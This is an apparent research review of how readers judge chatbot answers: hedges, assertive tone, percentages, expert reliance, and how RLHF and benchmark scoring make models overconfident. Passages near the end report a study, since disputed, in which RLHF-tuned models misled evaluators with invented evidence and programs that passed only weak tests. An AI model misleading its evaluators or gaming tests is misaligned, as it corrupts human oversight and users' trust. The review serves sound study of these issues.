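In more assertive texts, the researchers found more factual errors and the workers found fewer. The workers found errors a little over half as often as the researchers in cautious texts, and about a tenth as often in assertive ones. The same pattern appeared for texts that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed what an article reported. The workers' rate fell from 8.5% for cautious texts to 2.6% for assertive ones, while the researchers' rate rose from 14.6% to 19.3%.

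The researchers' error rates are rough. For each kind of error, they checked 300 texts across five instructions, or about 60 per instruction, so the rates of 24.6% and 12.5% represent roughly 15 and 7 texts with errors. They were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

The instructions affected length as well as tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Whatever the tone, a worker who checks two claims is more likely to find the false one than a worker who checks ten, which could explain part of the workers' better performance on cautious texts.

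Complicated language did not have the same effect. The other two instructions asked for either short words and simple language or long words and technical terms. Workers found factual errors about equally often in both (5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the complex ones), while the researchers found fewer in the complex texts (18.6% against 25.0%). This is consistent with the effect being specific to assertiveness, but workers also tended to rate simpler texts as less assertive, so the two qualities are hard to separate.

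The workers may have formed a general impression of a text first and looked for errors with that impression in mind. Earlier in the study, the researchers sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true, and workers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in these responses. If a bad impression makes people see more factual errors, an assertive tone could make them see fewer by creating a good impression.

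### Probability words and percentages

Verbal hedges are open to interpretation. Of the 25 people who saw Marvin's openings, 17 relied on "It is likely it's" and only 6 on "It is probable it's", although the two mean nearly the same thing. Smaller differences mean little, because each person accounts for 4 percentage points. For example, 100% relied on "I am confident it's" and 92% on "I'm confident it's", and fewer people relied on "It's very likely it's" than on "It is likely it's" (56% against 68%).

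People split on phrases near the middle of the range. About half relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" and the other half chose to look the answer up. Zhou and colleagues suggest that frequent use of such phrases could cause more confusion than clarity. Their figures can't show why people disagreed. People may have interpreted the phrase differently, or they may have agreed that it meant, for example, 75% but differed in how much they dislike risk. Separating these explanations would require asking people what probability each phrase conveys.

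Other evidence suggests that the meanings do vary. Juanchich and colleagues chose phrases built on "certain" because these can convey probabilities from around 30% to 100%, depending on the words around them. Interpretation may also vary by culture, since people in different countries hedge differently, but Zhou and colleagues recruited only participants in the United States. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that most recent research on hedges in language models overlooks such nuances in how people communicate doubt.

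A percentage removes much of this ambiguity. Under the scoring in Marvin's game, relying on an answer gains points on average whenever the chance that it is right is above 50%. If an answer came with an accurate "70%", players could work out that relying on it would gain them 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3). If it came with "I'm pretty sure" and players split as they did in the first experiment, about half would make the worse choice, whatever the true chance was.

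Percentages have drawbacks as well. Kim and colleagues expressed uncertainty in words because earlier research found that people consider words more natural, and that even experts often misinterpret numbers and graphs of uncertainty. But they also cite an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which showing an AI system's confidence as a number improved people's performance at classifying opinions and answering questions. According to Zhou and colleagues, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues found that early overconfidence had lasting effects even when a system gave its confidence as a number.

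Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues showed one group a phrase and another group the matching percentage, so their results can't show which would bring a reader's reliance closer to the actual chance that an answer is right.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Lower agreement helps only if people reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues therefore split their results by whether the system's reply was right, in an unplanned analysis. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct. Because the questions were yes-or-no, a correct answer meant accepting a right reply or rejecting a wrong one.

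| What participants saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain replies only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, reply without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, reply with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, reply without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, reply with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

People who saw only plain replies accepted 67% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.5% of the right ones, so overreliance was a much bigger problem than underreliance. Hedges reduced overreliance, but people still accepted 48% of wrong replies with a first-person hedge and 52% of those with an impersonal one. People who answered the same questions without AI got only 35% wrong.

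The hedges made people reject more right replies as well as more wrong ones. Compared with unhedged replies in the same group, an impersonal hedge made people reject about 12 more of every 100 right replies and about 15 more of every 100 wrong ones. A first-person hedge made them reject about 3 more right replies and about 8 more wrong ones per 100.

Hedges placed at random made people reject wrong replies more often than right ones, probably because people could check. The first-person hedge raised the share of replies for which people did their own internet search from 23.0% to 34.1%, a significant increase. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google." Searching would tend to expose a wrong reply and confirm a right one. The impersonal hedge led to a smaller increase that was not significant (from 19.2% to 26.9%), which may be why it led people to reject more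 right replies.

Based on the figures in the table, a first-person hedge raises the share of correct final answers only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 57%. This assumes that people would react to a more accurate system as they did to this one.

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, adding an impersonal hedge to every reply would lower people's accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6%, and adding a first-person hedge would lower it from 87.3% to 85.5%. People would reject more right answers than wrong ones because nine times as many answers would be right.

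A hedge that is equally common on right and wrong answers has no cue validity. It can make people more careful in general, but it doesn't help them identify which answers need the care. If the impersonal hedge appeared only on the wrong replies of the same 90%-accurate chatbot, accuracy would rise from 88.6% to 90.1%. The gain is small because people in the experiment accepted about half of the wrong replies even with a hedge. They had no reason to treat a hedge as a reliable warning, since hedged replies were right as often as the others. People who played 50 rounds with a well-calibrated Marvin learned to reject nearly every hedged answer, so a hedge that follows accuracy could help more once readers have learned what it means.

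## Does the effect hold for knowledgeable users and in everyday use?

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people, answering questions that researchers had often chosen because lay people would struggle with them. Style could matter less to people who ask a chatbot about their own field, because they can compare the answer with what they already know. It could also matter less in everyday use at home or at work, where people choose their own questions and are affected by the result.

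### Self-rated knowledge

Steyvers and colleagues found no effect of self-rated knowledge on how well participants judged chatbot answers in their multiple-choice experiments. At the end, participants estimated what share of similar questions they would get right in each of ten topics. For each topic, the researchers compared people who put themselves above 50% with everyone else. Among those who had rated GPT-3.5's answers, the more confident group had an AUC of 0.600 and an ECE of 0.289, compared with 0.579 and 0.292 for the rest. They found no effect for PaLM2 either.

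This is a weak test of expertise. People can misjudge their own knowledge, and few of these participants claimed much. Their median estimate of their own score ranged from 30% in high-school physics to 45% in high-school world history, while guessing would give 25%. The "knowledgeable" group was therefore a minority who expected to get at least half the questions right, which is far below specialist knowledge. Participants also made their estimates after reading 40 fluent answers, which may have made some topics feel easier than they were.

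The Bayes factor for the difference in AUC was below 1, so the data slightly favoured no difference. Steyvers and colleagues count only values below a third as moderate evidence of no difference.

Other evidence suggests that real knowledge matters. Bower's better-informed judges marked writers down for false details, and the experts in Wu and Aji's study penalised major errors far more than online workers did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a theory predicting that people with little experience of a task are more likely to rely too much on automated aids.

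### Doctors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each doctor first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and uses a language model to write a reply with citations. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

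With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and 37 of the 46 improved. Chanda and colleagues also report counts from which the doctors' accuracy can be calculated separately for questions that CORA got right and wrong.

| Share of doctors' answers that were correct | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
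| After seeing it | 90% | 34% |

CORA's wrong answers led doctors to give up right ones despite their training, much as ChatGPT's wrong explanations had misled online workers in the experiment by Si and colleagues. In 17 of the 48 cases where a doctor started with the right answer and CORA disagreed, the doctor abandoned that answer.

Doctors would still have done better by always adopting CORA's answer, which was right 87.5% of the time, than they did by adding their own judgment. Specialists can also rely too little on a model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

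The doctors were more likely to follow CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one citation supported it. When they had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and 23 of 25 without it. When they had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% without it.

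Apparent support from sources was a reasonable cue for the doctors to use. On the 192 questions that three doctors each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. Rating answers on that cue alone would give an AUC of about 0.70, compared with roughly 0.60 for lay readers who rated models' ordinary explanations. Most of the wrong answers that the doctors missed seemed to have evidence behind them. Some of this pattern may arise because doctors who already found an answer convincing read its sources more generously.

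Chanda and colleagues did not vary the style or length of the answers, so their study can't show that polished writing sways doctors. The nearest evidence is another study summarised in *AI Consilium*. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

### Tone, subject and language

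In everyday use, people see many answers from the same chatbot and get used to how it talks. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this changes how people interpret a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure it's". The study reused the trivia game from the first experiment with Marvin, in which players see only the opening words of an answer. Fifty people each played with two agents on the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderately sure phrases for 20 answers. For the other ten, one agent sounded certain and the other doubtful.

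| Opening of the answer | Reliance on the usually sure agent | Reliance on the usually unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 95.2% | |
| Moderately sure | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Doubtful | | 9.6% |

People relied less on the moderate phrases when they came from the agent that usually sounded certain, for which "pretty sure" expressed less confidence than usual. The difference is smaller and less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Zhou and colleagues report a test value of 62, which seems to come from treating 1,000 resamples of the data as separate observations. With about 1,000 real choices for each agent, a simple calculation gives a gap of a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be due to chance.

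Players also rated the usually unsure agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the other agent), and only 39.8% were willing to work with it again, against 74% for the other. A company that made its chatbot more candid might therefore lose users, even if the change helped them.

Reliance also varied with the subject of the question. In another experiment with 50 people, players relied on answers worded with moderate confidence 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% for law. When the wording expressed doubt, they relied on the answers 14.6% of the time for mathematics and 7.3% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2% on average.

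Models also express certainty and doubt differently across languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages and include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. GPT-4o's phrases followed the conventions linguists have described for each language. In Japanese, 59% were weak phrases such as "I think". Strong phrases made up 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. These shares do not describe ordinary answers, because the researchers' instructions included equal numbers of sure and unsure examples.

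The researchers then had bilingual people play the trivia game in English and in their other language. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in general, so a hedge in Japanese may signal less doubt. GPT-4o's extra hedges in Japanese therefore gave readers little extra protection. A rule for when a chatbot should say "I think" could work well in English but leave Japanese users relying on too many wrong answers.

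### What users do in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people replied to chatbots, using 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. Some pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations, and were limited to those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The rest came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded, and were limited to those in English from the United States.

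In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model labelled each of these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it by saying it was wrong or offering a different answer. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

Users questioned hedged answers slightly more often. After adjusting for topic, model, answer length and point in the conversation, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of checking to accepting replies was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers as for unhedged ones. If unhedged answers drew 10 checks for every 100 acceptances, hedged ones would draw 11. The ratio of challenging to accepting replies was 1.04 times as high. In conversations where people were looking for information, checking was about 0.7 percentage points more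 common after hedged answers, and challenging was about 1.0 points more common.

These effects are far smaller than the one in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, where a first-person hedge raised the share of replies people looked up by about half. But the two studies measured different things. The chats don't show whether someone opened a search engine after reading a hedge. The researchers' word lists also counted any limit on certainty, such as "may be", which is much weaker than opening with "I'm not sure". Such phrases are common (62% of Grok's answers had one), so users have little reason to react to them.

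A confident tone had no consistent link with questioning. Across all the conversations, users checked confidently worded answers about as often as others and challenged them slightly more (a ratio of 1.08). When Biswas and Lin analysed 11 models separately, a confident tone went with less questioning for six and with more for none. They adjusted for answer length but do not report how length related to questioning. Adding length and markers for truncated texts barely improved predictions of how users would reply (the AUC rose from 0.615 to 0.621).

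Answers often invoked research, reports or experts without giving readers a way to check. Such language was flagged in 31.9% of the checkable answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A person who reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers found the language in only two thirds of them, so the true share may be nearer 21%. The saved conversations may also have lost some links that users saw on screen. Even so, the gap is wide, and it matters because sources that readers could open were what helped people tell right from wrong answers in the experiment with Theta.

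Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, the most sceptical tenth were those in which users questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because code that fails to run reveals the error immediately. Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations. In conversations with at least five checkable answers, the share of answers that users questioned stayed roughly flat throughout, so there is little sign that people became more or less wary over time.

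Logs can't show what users believed. "Accepting" here means that the user carried on without visible doubt, so it includes users who checked elsewhere, didn't care or were fooled. The study also excludes anyone who stopped replying, and it does not record which answers were right, so it can't show whether users questioned the answers that were wrong. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

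Logs also can't show that the wording caused the user's reply. A chatbot may hedge more on disputed medical questions, for example, and users may follow up more on those questions because their health is at stake. Hedges and follow-ups would then appear together even if nobody noticed the hedges.

### When people say they check

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, from December 2024 to January 2025. ("Hallucinations" are false but plausible statements by a language model.) Of those who answered about checking, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, 51% selectively and 11% never.

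People who checked only some answers mostly chose which ones based on what was at stake. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when an answer had to be correct. Several also relied on gut feeling and checked answers that seemed strange, unclear or illogical.

It makes sense to check answers more carefully when the stakes are higher, since an error in a university essay matters more than one in a dinner recipe. Checking only when an answer seems wrong is riskier, because a polished answer such as ChatGPT's on fingerprints can be wrong without seeming so. Of the people who said they had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by their poor content. This figure probably overstates how easy errors are to spot, because people can only report the errors they noticed. Another 14% were unsure whether they had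 ever come across a hallucination.

The 38% of participants who said they always check is probably an overestimate, since some of them also admitted to accepting a chatbot's summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on chatbot output without checking its accuracy. They recruited their own participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and showed them an example of a hallucination, which immediately made at least two of them more suspicious. Of the participants, 31% reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, while 49% said their trust had not changed.

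The survey took place once, so it can't show how habits develop over months of use. The closest evidence is the 50-round game with Marvin, in which early confident errors led to worse decisions later. Players found out after each round whether they had chosen well, but chatbot users often don't get this feedback.

### As models become more accurate

Suppose readers give every answer an 80% chance of being correct. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time, they overestimate its accuracy by 20 points. If it is right 80% of the time, their average rating matches its accuracy, and if it is right 95% of the time, they underestimate it by 15 points. Their AUC is 0.5 in all three cases.

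Checking also becomes less worthwhile as chatbots improve. Someone who checks answers at random finds an error in two of every five checks when the chatbot is 60% accurate, but in only one of every 20 when it is 95% accurate. Many people would reasonably stop checking and miss the remaining errors, but they could still accept fewer wrong answers overall. If readers caught half of the errors at 60% accuracy, they would accept 20 wrong answers in every 100. At 95%, they would accept five even if they caught none. Improvement would leave people worse off only if they used the chatbot for more tasks, or more important ones, because it was usually right.

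These figures are assumptions, but some measurements are relevant to them. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, 49% of the smallest model's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for a larger model of the same family and 15% for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three. Readers who trust a confident tone therefore make fewer mistakes with a better model. However, they may not get better at spotting the remaining errors. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants' AUC was about 0.6 for all three models, although the models' accuracy on the questions used ranged from 50% to 63%.

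The remaining errors may also fall on questions where readers know least. Before seeing CORA's answers, the dermatologists correctly answered 73% of the questions CORA got right and 52% of those it got wrong, so its errors tended to fall on questions the doctors also found hard. If the same is true of better models, fewer readers will know enough to catch each error. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same readers answers from models of different accuracy.

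The conversation logs do not suggest that better models make people less critical. In WildChat, users questioned 20.1% of the checkable answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of those from a later version of GPT-4o. In ShareChat, they questioned 37.6% of ChatGPT's answers from reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, and 32.5% of its other answers. People may have asked the newer models harder questions or become more wary of chatbots in general, and the logs don't show whether the additional answers they questioned were wrong.

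## Why do chatbots sound surer than they are?

Readers react to hedges, but chatbots seldom hedge. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. About 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt when the prompt contained only the question, compared with about 65% when the researchers asked the models to state how sure they were. Across the prompts that added something to the question, 20% of answers claimed certainty and 14% hedged.

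Almost half of the answers that claimed certainty were wrong. The wording still carried some information, because these answers were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers and 25% for guessing. On these figures, a reader who rated every "certain" answer above every hedged one would have an AUC of about 0.60, similar to the lay readers in the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

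Zhou and colleagues trace the shortage of doubt to the stage of training in which people judge a model's answers.

### Training on human preferences

A model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably answer questions, so developers usually tune it first on example answers and then on people's opinions of its answers. The second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

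RLHF starts with comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers train another program, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

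Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because a chatbot can drift into strange text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

$$R - \lambda D$$

D measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

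This process can produce long or confident answers even if nobody wants them. Evaluators who can't check an answer rely on the cues described earlier, and the reward model learns whatever predicts their choices. Tuning can then amplify a slight preference. Suppose evaluators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. By the formula above, the longer answer scores 0.20 points more. In theory, the best possible tuning under the penalty multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.20/\lambda}$. The odds rise about 150-fold with λ at 0.04, the setting in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), and about fivefold with λ at 0.12. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it can still turn a slight preference among evaluators into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

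### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues tuned Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, on three datasets of paired answers. In the first, people had chosen between answers to open questions from the web. In the second, the better answer was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In the third, a model had written both replies in each conversation, the worse one under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

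| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after tuning for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins for the longest of eight original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

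To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared the tuned and original models' answers within each band. On web questions, almost all of the tuned model's gain in reward disappeared. It had scored higher mainly because it wrote longer answers, which the reward model tended to rate more highly.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest score to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens for web questions. Models tuned on this formula won about as many comparisons as models tuned on the learned rewards.

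Length alone doesn't explain those wins. On web questions, the model tuned for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight original answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to be more descriptive to make them longer. The judges were OpenAI models imitating human evaluators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may themselves favour length.

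The reward models' scores rose with length in all three collections, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.72. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model for web questions picked the preferred answer 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. Chance is 50%, so it had apparently learned little besides length. The reward model for technical questions fell from 70% to 61.9%, so it had learned more besides length. Another change to the reward models' training weakened the link with length without lowering accuracy, which suggests that better methods can reduce the bias.

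These experiments used one small model from 2023, and developers have changed their methods since. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some asked for a single fact ("Who wrote 1984?"), some for a one-line command, and some were so vague that the best reply was to ask for clarification. The researchers wrote the shortest adequate reply to each prompt and counted how many more characters each model used. They then took each model's median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

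GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy, with 23 extra characters. GPT-4 had 51, and GPT-5.2 had 87, which made it the ninth least wordy of the 76 models. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation, and a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. Preference training doesn't always produce wordy models either, since OpenAI also used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 Turbo.

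When asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word. Gemini 3 Pro also gave Jupiter's diameter in miles and kilometres and the number of Earths that would fit inside it. These details are correct, but they also make an answer look expert. Borisov and colleagues sent every prompt through the companies' programming interfaces with no other instructions, so the models may behave differently in consumer apps.

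### Evaluators' dislike of doubt

Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar bias in how evaluators respond to certainty and doubt. They gave a publicly available reward model questions about capital cities, paired with openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that claimed certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the formula above applies to these scores, the model predicts that people would prefer a plain opening to a hedged one more than 99% of the time. However, the openings did not name a city, so the scores may partly reflect how odd the unfinished answers were.

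The evaluators' own choices were much less lopsided. In the four collections of comparisons behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Claims of certainty were not favoured either, appearing in slightly fewer preferred texts (2.72%) than rejected ones (2.95%). In direct comparisons, evaluators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that claimed certainty.

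Evaluators' dislike of hedging may be partly reasonable. In the exam questions, hedged answers were wrong more often than answers that claimed certainty. If the same was true of the texts that evaluators compared, they may have rejected some hedged texts for their errors rather than their tone. The figures can't show how often this happened, because nobody changed the wording while keeping the content fixed.

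The clearest sign that RLHF changes the tone comes from comparing models at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the original model and the version tuned on example answers both hedged more often than they claimed certainty, while the version tuned with human feedback claimed certainty more often than it hedged. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, although the researchers could only compare the original models with ones that had gone through both kinds of tuning. The reversal is consistent with the reward model's low scores for claims of certainty, because Zhou and colleagues had asked the models to express how sure they were. A model that has learned to avoid expressing doubt will tend to claim certainty when it has to do one or the other.

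### More convincing, but no more correct?

Training a chatbot to please evaluators could also make its errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tuned one small model to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether each answer or program was right, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

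After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after tuning, people accepted more of the later answers. With a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the share of these wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The researchers noticed that the original model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes defending one option at the start and the other at the end. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

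These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because they made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The figures from Wen and colleagues should carry little weight until someone repeats all the experiments with corrected code.

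Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model for the programming experiment, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. Their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. A program that handled only easy cases could therefore earn the reward and satisfy the evaluators, so the result has more to do with weak testing than with persuasive writing.

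### Explanations that don't depend on evaluators' taste

Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that a model sounds sure because it states an answer and then generates text to justify it. After "The answer is C", the most likely continuation is an argument for C, because people who write such a sentence usually go on to defend it. This would explain why the text that follows a doubtful answer reads much like the text that follows a safe one, but not why the original GPT-3 produced hedges more often than expressions of certainty, while the version tuned with human feedback did the opposite. Stating an answer first could shape the supporting text, while preference training removes the hedge at the start.

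In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues blame much of this overconfidence on the tests developers use to compare models. Most of the popular ones give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten more right and scores 70, but gives 30 wrong answers. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

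Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering pays on average only when the chance of being right is above t:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > t$$

When t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, as in the trivia game with Marvin. Under this rule, the model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 40. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

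This account explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains less well why they don't hedge. A grader who checks only the answer gives full marks to "I'm not sure, but I think it's C" if C is right. Hedging therefore doesn't change a model's score on such tests, whereas evaluators seem to mark hedged answers down.

### Do hedges track what the model knows?

Hedging more often would help readers only if the chatbot hedged on the answers they should doubt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed testing this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* by comparing how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it.

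Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to a claim from its wording alone, from 0 to 1. Another language model estimates it, and its estimates for common phrases roughly matched those of people in a survey. For consistency, the researchers put the same question to the model 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original one. If five do, the model's confidence is 0.75. For an answer that makes one claim,

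$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

Suppose a model answers "1961" to a question about a birth year, and five of the 20 new answers give other years. A flat "1961" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.75. If "I think it was 1961" has a decisiveness of 0.7, its faithfulness is 0.95.

Consistency measures a model's confidence, not its accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong date all 20 times it is asked, its confidence is 1, and stating that date without hedging counts as perfectly faithful.

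Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. They averaged faithfulness equally across confidence levels, so a model that always answers flatly scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain usually helped only a little. Gemini Ultra had the best score, 0.70, and GPT-4's best was 0.63, when the prompt also included examples.

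Even 0.70 is weaker than it looks, because a model that worded every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, whatever its confidence, would score 0.75. Its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. A model can therefore score above 0.5 by hedging more in general, without matching its hedges any better to its confidence. The researchers' plots of individual answers support this reading, since decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated even for the best combinations of model and prompt.

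In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how confident chatbots' answers sounded with whether the answers were right. They collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sounded and trained a small program to predict the ratings. They used its predictions to compute the ECE and AUC of a chatbot's wording, just as for a reader's ratings. The table gives results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions so hard that GPT-5 mini answers about 20% of them correctly. For the AUC, the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

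| Model | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, asked to hedge | AUC, ordinary prompt | AUC, asked to hedge | AUC, asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
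| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With an ordinary prompt, the wording of four of these six models barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised its AUC from 0.62 to 0.82, which means its hedges fell mostly on its wrong answers. The same request did almost nothing for GPT-5. When GPT-5 had to give its confidence as a number, the AUC was 0.72, so its numbers separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but its wording did not reflect this. Claude Sonnet 4's wording was a much better guide than its numbers, which were no better than guessing.

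The ECE values are high partly because the questions are hard. On an easier set, where GPT-5 mini gets nearly 60% right, its ECE with an ordinary prompt was 0.25. The scores are also calculated as if each hedge had one agreed meaning. Tao and colleagues started with 50,000 ratings and kept the 12,762 that fell close to the average for their level of confidence, which removed much of the disagreement between readers. They acknowledge that a phrase such as "I believe" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

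GPT-5's wording was a better guide to whether its answers were correct when it reasoned at some length first than when it answered immediately. This fits the conjecture by Steyvers and colleagues, since a model that has already weighed alternatives has less need to defend whatever it wrote first, but reasoning could also help in other ways.

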